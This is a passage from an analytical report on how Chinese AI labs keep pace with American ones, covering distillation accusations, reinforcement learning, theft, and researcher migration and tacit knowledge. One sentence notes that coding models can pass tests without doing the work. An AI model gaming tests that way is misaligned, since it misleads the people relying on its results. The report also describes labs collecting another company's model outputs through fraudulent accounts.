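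Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. On GPQA, it finds that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same score. On MATH the saving was a hundredfold or more, but Epoch AI distrusts that figure because it depends so heavily on one test. It also looked at models with a broader range of skills. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. GPT-5-mini, which is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, lost to it only 56% to 44% when people compared their answers, though it does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

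If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as the earlier estimate of the compute gap assumed, a threefold compute saving from distillation would be worth six and a half months, and a fivefold saving almost ten. Distillation alone could then explain how Chinese labs stay as close as they do. The benefit lasts only as long as the student model's developer can keep getting access to new teacher models.

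### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude models' answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which violated its terms and its ban on use from China. It said it had traced each campaign with high confidence to a particular lab, and DeepSeek's to individual researchers. In September it published larger numbers and more names in *Countering misuse of AI* (2026).

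| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

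Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, suggests that an exchange may run to 10,000 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek's February total would be 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen. MiniMax's would be 130 billion, over 30 times what DeepSeek used for that distillation. Alibaba's would be 1.5 trillion, about 4% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3-Max's training data.

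However, the counts are a poor measure of benefit. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning transcripts it already had. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and the counts may include these requests.

The evidence is clearer on how quickly a rival can start distilling a new model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But distillation can begin only when outsiders can use a model. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its two restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

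In April a White House memo also accused groups based in China of copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that officials believe this lets the groups release models that seem equal for a fraction of the cost. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

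The three labs that Anthropic named in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and the six did not answer The Next Web in September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Beijing made a counter-accusation in July, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

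The commentary from Fudan University makes the charge of double standards more fully. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and nobody called that theft. This is a fair point about how Americans describe the practice, but it has no bearing on how much Chinese labs gained from it. On that question, the commentary argues that a lab can't get a better network design or a cheaper way of running a model by copying another model's answers, and that Chinese labs have produced several of both.

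The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to determine how much a model gained from distillation. In July, researchers objected that American officials had no evidence that Moonshot had distilled the model, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September figures partly address this objection, since they show 23 million exchanges in the months around K3's release. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But proof that a lab collected answers does not establish which of its model's abilities came from them.

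Outside analysts tend to give distillation a smaller role than the American agencies do. Chan told Congress that it can improve models only "to a limited extent" and does not fully explain China's progress. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, is much more alarmed by the practice but still calls its role "not decisive". Anthropic says Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part", but Anthropic competes with these labs and uses the point to argue for chip controls, which is reason to discount its view somewhat. Anthropic also reports significant gains from distillation in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but gives no figures.

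American companies can make distillation harder. Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, but then turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, which it thought less well protected. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the government can do much about the grey market in access to American models, because that market also serves ordinary Chinese users and makes too much money.

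### Why labs must run their own reinforcement learning

A student that only imitates its teacher tends to struggle with long tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After a mistake, the teacher's transcripts are little help because they don't show how to recover from a mistake the teacher never made.

Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the model on its own attempts. In DeepSeek's version, the model tries the same problem several times and a grader gives each attempt a reward r. The training signal for attempt i is

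(r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The useful examples depend on what this model gets right and wrong, so a lab can't simply collect them from someone else's model. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better than its teacher, which imitation alone is unlikely to do.

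A lab needs a lot of infrastructure for this. For coding, it has to set up thousands of environments, each a software project in which a model can edit files and run tests, and then run many attempts in each. It also has to detect when the model passes the tests without doing the work. Epoch AI, drawing on Lambert, concludes that labs short of compute will probably still have to build these environments and do the training themselves.

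Rival labs can get some help from a stronger model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and developers who train on a stronger model's outputs also use it to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. But a lab still has to decide which tasks to include and work out why a training run has stopped improving.

### Remote theft

Remote theft could give a rival the weights, training code and experiment logs that the other routes leave out. An intruder who copied a lab's weights would have a finished model, possibly an unreleased one, and could run it at once with enough chips. Stolen code and logs might be more useful in the long run, because they record methods and failures that would help with later models. But code written for one company's machines takes work to adapt, and a stolen copy goes out of date as the owner improves the original.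 The accusations of 2026 concern answers that labs collected from running models, not stolen weights. That is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights, because a victim may not notice a theft and has reasons to keep quiet about one. A mobility control does nothing to stop an intruder who works from abroad, though it might stop an employee from leaving with files.

### What the routes cover together

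A capable Chinese lab could probably get close to the public frontier without stealing anything or hiring anyone from an American lab. It could start from a Chinese base model, add published methods, pursue the directions that American products reveal and train on those products' answers. It would still need chips and would have to run its own reinforcement learning.

How much each route contributes is uncertain. Chan, Cheung and Epoch AI offer judgements about distillation, but none measures its share against the other routes. SCSP notes that it's impossible to tell from benchmark scores alone how much progress is home-grown and how much comes from distillation. Epoch AI also doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose 2% to 3% when other firms in similar technologies increased their research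 spending by 10%. Market value is a rough proxy for model quality, so this is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

Even a good study would struggle to measure how much each route contributed, because one route can substitute for another. R1 may have drawn on OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's outputs and DeepSeek's earlier research. If DeepSeek had lacked any one of these, it might have reached the same point a few weeks or months later using the others.

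The lawful routes and distillation all start from something a lab has published, released or announced, so they give a rival little access to a model still in testing or to a training method that leaves no visible trace in the product.

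## What do researchers carry that papers and models do not?

A researcher who joins a rival can bring know-how that papers and downloaded models leave out. The classic evidence comes from a study of laser builders in the 1970s.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, in 1968 and kept it secret for two years before announcing it in January 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

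In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the know-how for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed staff at each. He later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how by checking whether it had a working laser.

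Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

But help given freely often failed too, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks the struggling laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to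 its neighbour. He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

A ban on hiring would have stopped only some of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped between laboratories. Four involved someone moving for a long period, on a fellowship, a student placement or temporary work. The others required visits and phone calls, often several rounds. Reinvention was also possible, since a British and a French laboratory built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

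Collins warned that his example suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and experimental. He later studied a much longer delay, in which Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire loses energy, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge and partly because of distrust (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, 2000). A *Nature* editorial on the affair, *A little knowledge* (2014), calls the importance of tacit knowledge "moot" and describes how the failed attempts bred antagonism between the laboratories. AI labs have less reason to doubt one another, because anyone can try a released model and see that it works.

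Software also differs from a laser in that a computer runs copied code exactly as written. A stolen training program therefore gives a rival much more than a physics paper would. But the rival still can't learn from it why the engineers chose one setting over another, or what to do when a run on different machines goes wrong.

### What an AI researcher knows

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND that drew on 20 experts, found that know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of it fills tens of thousands of lines of code, but some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

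Researchers know which experiments failed. Without that knowledge, outsiders may spend months on an idea that a competitor has already dropped. For example, Buck and Anders suggest in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not bring enormous gains.

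Researchers also learn to keep a large training run stable, to design evaluations and practice environments, and to notice when new data is making a model worse. *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* (Cheng, 2026) relays a report that a bad batch of data harmed Tencent's Hy3 model in May 2026, about a month before its release.

Researchers can also tell a rival which research directions to bet on. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI was already doing the work behind o1 by November 2023, ten months before it released the model. Someone who left for a rival during those months could have told it which approach to pursue. One commenter on their essay adds that people inside a lab may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that hearing about this work is far more informative than reading online posts.

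In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, says that as moving between the US and China becomes harder, "what stops moving is the tacit layer." Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it more difficult.

The value of this knowledge is hard to estimate. Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier lab is about as informative as seeing public and semi-public information 2.5 months early. But they were asking what helps make AI safe, and they consider algorithms the least important inside knowledge for that purpose. A competitor would care about algorithms much more. Buck also talks to lab employees often, so a company in Hangzhou would probably learn more from a recruit than he would from taking a job at a lab.

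Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took a statistical approach. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε,

where y is a model's score and c its training compute. The term δ captures progress that all developers share over time, ν the lasting advantage of a particular developer, and ε whatever is peculiar to the model. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The developer's advantage explained between 14% and 34% of the differences among models, depending on which ones the researchers included.

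These results suggest that a recruit can't make up for a severe shortage of chips. But the compute behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, so other factors look small by comparison. Two labs competing in the same month may differ only tenfold in compute, and know-how then matters more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of the compute gap, that advantage equals about five months of growth.

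No single person could carry all of a developer's advantage, which includes good data and access to stronger models to learn from, as well as skill. The advantage is also unreliable. Among models from the same company, those near the top used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, though some of them may have been built for other purposes. The data stop in March 2025, so they include few models trained to reason.

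### What a rival can relearn by experiment

Collins (2001) counted as tacit both the knowledge scientists cannot write down and the knowledge they have not written down. Much of what an AI researcher knows could be written down but hasn't been, and a rival with enough chips can rediscover it.

Suppose a lab has five promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes three weeks to test at full scale. If the lab tests them one at a time, it will need three tests on average to find the one that works. A recruit who already knows which idea works saves an average of two tests, or six weeks. A lab with enough chips to test all five at once would save compute but no time. Recruits are therefore worth more to a lab that is short of chips, as most Chinese labs are.

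| Know-how | How a rival could relearn it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which ideas failed | Repeat the tests | Some ideas fail only in very large models |
| How to keep a big run stable | Train big models and record what goes wrong | Every lesson costs chip time |
| How to build evaluations and environments | Build them and watch how models cheat | Engineers' time |
| Which direction to bet on | Place several bets, or wait for a revealing product | Some methods leave no trace in the product |
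| What the other lab plans next | No experiment can answer this | Only insiders know |

A follower also can't replace a recruit with experiments that need more compute than it has. If a method helps only at ten times the largest scale a Chinese lab can run, the lab can't confirm this itself. But it needs the information less urgently, because it could not yet use the method.

Researchers learn things from running experiments that they don't learn from a recruit's answers. Another commenter on Buck and Anders's essay points out that someone who could read everything inside a lab would still learn less than someone who ran experiments there. Engineers who have only worked in China can develop judgement by running their own experiments. Epoch AI suggests that labs short of compute may be more willing to risk trying unusual ideas, because they lose less when a run fails.

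### Four researchers who moved

Several of the labs that hired famous researchers improved afterwards, but each made many other changes at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the recruits contributed.

Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist on 17 December 2025. He was 28 and reported directly to the company's president, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Cheng writes that Yao took charge of the language-model department, concentrated people and chips on its main models, and kept pressing executives for more computing power. Tencent, which critics had called slow, released Hy3 in July 2026. By Tencent's own benchmarks, the model came close to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

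Over the same months, Tencent dissolved its AI Lab, moved the core staff into Yao's department, and hired several people from ByteDance's infrastructure and post-training teams. Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, which describes an early version of the model, calls it the first trained on rebuilt infrastructure. Yao may have made many of these changes. That would make him a good manager of research, but it would not mean that the improvement came from OpenAI's secrets. Hy3 also did not clearly bring China closer to the American frontier, since the two models it approached were already six to eight months behind when CAISI tested them.

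ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui in February 2025. He had spent 17 years at Google and was one of the main researchers in charge of its Gemini models, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) reports that his new job covered basic research, including infrastructure and algorithms for large models. Several team leaders began reporting to him, including the one who had led development of ByteDance's Doubao model, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

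A year later, ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) reported that on 16 February 2026 Seed 2.0 ranked sixth for text and third for images on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers. One day's rank doesn't show how far the company had climbed since Wu arrived, and ByteDance had also recruited Zhou Chang, former technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team. Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) puts the company's 2026 AI budget at nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), with more than half for chips and 5 billion yuan for recruiting specialists and funding research.

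The effect of Zhou Hao's move from Google DeepMind to Alibaba is even harder to isolate. Alibaba's Qwen models were already strong in January 2025, when DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. Later gains could come from the distillation Anthropic alleges, more compute, or the rest of a large and experienced team.

Moonshot can't be compared before and after Yang Zhilin's arrival, because he founded it. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* presents him as one of the returnees leading AI development in China. By December 2026 his company led the Chinese open-weight field on Raschka's measure. Yang can't have learned how to train a reasoning model at Carnegie Mellon, since he founded Moonshot more than a year before the first one came out. Whatever he brought home was more general, such as research judgement, contacts and the confidence of investors.

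To measure a recruit's effect, an analyst would compare the hiring lab's progress with that of a similar lab that hired nobody. Such a lab is hard to find because the leading Chinese labs compete for the same people. The timing of the hires also makes their effect hard to isolate. ByteDance recruited Wu while it was under pressure from DeepSeek, and Tencent hired Yao amid complaints that it was slow. Labs that have fallen behind have the most room to improve, whether or not they hire a star researcher.

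### What firms gain from recruits

Economists call it "learning by hiring" when a firm gains knowledge by recruiting from firms that have more of it. The largest recent study of this in AI is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They used about 535 million employment records to map AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They then scored each firm with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. A firm scores well if it attracts people from firms that themselves attract people.

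When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value (including debt) was about 2.3% higher the following year. The comparison controlled for the size of the firm's AI workforce, so where recruits come from seems to matter as well as how many there are. Firms whose position improved sharply also gained value relative to similar firms that had previously followed the same trend.

A gain of 2.3% is modest, and investors may have been rewarding a firm's prospects or reputation rather than what its recruits taught it. Li and colleagues also counted only moves within the United States, within Europe or within Southeast Asia, so their data don't cover an engineer's move from California to Beijing. Such a move could matter more, because the two firms have fewer other ways to learn from each other, or less, if the recruit has to work with different chips, unfamiliar software and a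 much smaller budget.

In the United States, only 73% of the firms at the centre of the AI network in one year were still there the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers.

### Linwei Ding and the files from Google

Employees can also carry codified knowledge. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023, according to the prosecution evidence in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described chips and the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

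A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

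On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, a Chinese start-up investor and three of the investor's affiliates.

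A rule against leaving for a rival would have done little to protect these files. Ding finished copying them eight months before he prepared to resign, and he could have sent them to China without going there himself. Tighter limits on what staff can see or upload would have helped more. Even with the files, a start-up would not have had Google's abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

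### Why a mover's knowledge ages

When Ding moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, 19 months had passed since he copied the oldest of them. A researcher's memory of a former employer's work also goes out of date, because the work continues after the researcher leaves.

Suppose a Chinese lab normally learns an American lab's methods L months late, through papers, products and its own experiments. It then hires someone who knows everything the American lab knows. On the first day the knowledge lag falls to zero. A month later the American lab has a month of discoveries that the recruit never saw, so the lag is one month. After t months it is

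the smaller of t and L.

If L is six months, the benefit is gone after six months, because by then the lab would have learned everything the recruit knew through the usual routes. The hire gives the lab a one-time gain but doesn't change how quickly it learns afterwards.

The lab has to keep hiring to stay close. Let L be the lag without new recruits. If a recruit arrives every T months, the average lag is T/2 when T is less than L, and L − L²/(2T) when T is longer. If L is six months, one recruit a year cuts the average lag to four and a half months, and one every three months cuts it to one and a half. Hiring does not shorten the implementation lag.

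Real recruits do less than this, because few people know everything a lab knows and recruits need time to become useful. Buck and Anders think a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. If a recruit takes three months to settle in and rebuild familiar tools, half of a six-month advantage has gone before the new lab first applies the knowledge. Tencent released Hy3 more than six months after it appointed Yao. That same month, another former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, joined Yao's department.

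Some knowledge also loses its value faster than other knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Knowing which idea worked best last spring stops being an advantage once someone publishes it, while skill in diagnosing a failing training run may remain useful through several generations of models. When Yang started Moonshot, most of the useful knowledge he still had from his time in America was probably this kind of skill.

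A recruit who stays in touch with former colleagues can keep learning from them. The only Scottish laboratory in Collins's study got its know-how from American scientists who had earned their doctorates in the same research group as one of its members, eight or ten years earlier. "They're still one of our family," that member told Collins. A ban on new moves would not end such friendships.

Because knowledge ages, a ban would also take time to work. On the first day of the ban, the rival would still have everything its latest recruits knew. Its lag would then grow by up to a month each month until it reached L, after which the ban would not increase it further.

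## How many AI researchers move between the United States and China?

A lab that relies on recruits to learn its rival's methods has to keep hiring, so the effect of a ban depends on how many researchers would otherwise move each year. Nobody publishes that number for AI. Some available counts are stocks, which show where people are at one moment, and others are flows, which show how many moved during a period. News reports often present stocks as flows.

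### Researchers who leave the United States

The best evidence on departures comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who followed named individuals. They began with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Exactly 100 of them had an undergraduate degree from China and were at an American institution. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

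If the same share left for China every year, ten departures per hundred over six years works out at

1 − 0.9^(1/6) ≈ 1.7% a year.

With a sample of 100, the true six-year rate could be from about 5% to 18%, or 0.8% to 3.2% a year. The study also leaves out everyone who arrived after 2019, and younger researchers may be more willing to leave now that they can do frontier work in China.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded startups (including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot), two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed founded startups in the United States. These numbers are too small to show that the most able researchers leave, and some of the ten may have gone because they had offers of senior posts.

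Recent reports suggest that departures are rising. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that headhunters had moved more than 30 US-based AI researchers to China in a year, up from a low single-digit number the year before. The figure counts moves made within a year by people whom Chinese employers wanted enough to pay a recruiter. But it leaves out anyone who moved through a former colleague, and some of the increase may only reflect greater use of headhunters. A University of Texas doctoral student told Nikkei Asia that about 30% of the AI researchers they know return to China. This is one person's impression, though it concerns a younger group than the one Sheehan and Zhuang followed.

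The number of scientists moving to China has also risen across science as a whole. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of 1.2 million scholars, in which the number returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The study covers every field and counts ethnically Chinese scientists who came from any foreign country. A CNN count limited to scientists leaving the United States found at least 85 rising and established scientists who had joined Chinese institutions full-time since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025).

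Observers disagree about how pay at Chinese AI companies compares with pay in Silicon Valley. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, says the two are now "pretty comparable" (quoted in The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large. If Lee is right, Chinese companies could still attract more people by raising pay.

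### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times ran the same story as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A version from the Indian news agency IANS, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), describes the one as making "the reverse move from the United States to China". The ratio does not measure how many Chinese researchers return home, though a reader could easily conclude that 30 go to America for every one who comes back.

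It comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Ma and Binyi Yang. They took 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and recorded where each had earned an undergraduate degree and where each worked. They treat the country of the degree as the researcher's origin. The ratio divides one stock by another:

(authors with Chinese first degrees who work in the US) / (authors with American first degrees who work in China) = 30.

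Neither group includes returnees such as Yang Zhilin, who has a Tsinghua degree and works in China, so these data would not distinguish him from someone who had never left. A researcher born in Shanghai who took a first degree in Michigan and then went home would count as an American working in China. The ratio was 46 to one in 2022, but that figure came from a much smaller sample, which can't have included more than a handful of American-educated researchers in China. Even the 2025 sample contains at most about 60 of them.

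The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to be stocks too, comparing where researchers work with where they earned their first degrees, regardless of when they moved. In the sample of 10,280, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had American first degrees, a difference of about 2,160 people. For China, the shares were 41% and 57%, a net loss of about 1,640. Rounding could explain the gaps between these estimates and the reported figures.

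The share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The Economist's own count, based on 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, found a share of nearly 70%, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. This supports the 69% figure, although both counts use the same conference and method. City AM also says the share has more than doubled since 2019, but Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 37% that year, so it has less than doubled.

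This rise does not necessarily mean that fewer researchers leave China, because those who return also count as working there. In The Economist's data, 70% of Chinese-educated researchers work in China, but about 60% did their postgraduate studies there. So at least 10% must work in China after either returning from graduate school abroad or going straight to work without postgraduate study.

The share of AI researchers in the United States who were educated in China has also risen by four percentage points since 2022. This is compatible with more Chinese-educated researchers working in China, because China educated 57% of the conference's authors in 2025, up from 46% in 2022.

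### Fewer arrivals, and the 89% fall

The number of researchers who arrive today limits how many can go home in the 2030s with what they have learned. The Financial Times reported that the share of Tsinghua engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about 50% to 20%. Tsinghua is only one university, but it supplied 4% of the NeurIPS 2025 authors in The Economist's sample, four times as many as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Conference data will take years to show such a change. As IANS points out, many of the researchers in the 2025 data probably decided to study or work in America before the latest visa limits.

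Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year alone. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* repeats both percentages for "AI scholars". However, the report's mobility section measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, as a 12-month rolling average. For the United States, this average peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 in 2025.

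The 89% probably comes from this series, in which case it measures a fall in the net gain, not in arrivals. Suppose 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. If 1,000 arrive again but 967 leave, the net gain falls by 89%, to 33, although just as many people came.

The figure also shows almost nothing about China. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent outside China from papers, datasets and models. The fall could come from fewer Canadians and Germans arriving, or from more Indians going home. Tech.co's *Report: US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes a similar chart of net flows. It dates the start of the decline to late 2022 and attributes the decline to cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by big companies and other countries' efforts to build their own AI.

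### The people behind DeepSeek

Researchers can also start from a Chinese lab and work out where its staff came from. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) does this for the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records each author's institutions. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, covering seven papers and 356 authors.

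Of the 271 DeepSeek authors with recorded affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and the remaining 46 had foreign affiliations only in other countries. Most of the American stays were short. In the first edition, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent one year in the United States. In the update, 13 of the 271 authors (under 5%) had spent five years or more there. An American doctorate usually takes about five years, so few of DeepSeek's authors can have earned one.

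The lab's core has more foreign experience. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had careers entirely in China. Authors with American affiliations are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations. In the first edition they averaged 2,168, about twice the average for all authors. But citation counts can't be used to measure how much American training improved anyone's work, because older researchers have had more time to collect citations and go abroad, and American universities pick students who are already strong.

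DeepSeek's author lists include people who are not researchers, which probably raises the all-China share. Its V3 paper lists 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff alongside 148 researchers and engineers. But OpenAlex seems to confuse people who have the same name. It places one DeepSeek author at Boston Children's Hospital and shows the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States. If a namesake's career has been added to an engineer's record, the engineer will appear to have more American experience and more citations than they really do. OpenAlex also misses any job or internship that led to no publication.

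Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston take this as a sign that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But a sample of DeepSeek authors will consist mostly of people who live in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 100 go home and ten of those join DeepSeek. A survey of DeepSeek would show that all ten had returned, although 90% of the original group had stayed in America. An estimate of how many people leave has to start with people who are in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang's did.

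The DeepSeek data show that a Chinese lab can fill most of its posts with people who never trained in America. But DeepSeek might have done less well without the 80 who had been there, because one experienced colleague can teach many others. DeepSeek also may not be typical of Chinese labs.

### How many people a control would have to stop

The Carnegie sample and Sheehan and Zhuang's departure rate of 1.7% a year suggest that roughly 60 researchers with Chinese first degrees leave the United States for China each year. About 5,860 of the 10,280 authors in the sample had Chinese first degrees, and 31% of those, or about 1,800, worked outside China. If we assume that four-fifths of them were in the United States, that makes roughly 1,450 people. The sample covers 40% of the conference, so the full number would be about 3,600, and 1.7% of that is about 60.

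| Group in the United States | People | Share leaving for China each year | Departures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-educated NeurIPS 2025 authors, low rate | 3,600 | 0.8% | 30 |
| Same group, central rate | 3,600 | 1.7% | 60 |
| Same group, high rate | 3,600 | 3.2% | 115 |
| Same group, if 30% return within six years | 3,600 | 5.8% | 210 |
| Chinese-educated AI authors and inventors of all kinds | 60,000 | 1.7% | 1,000 |

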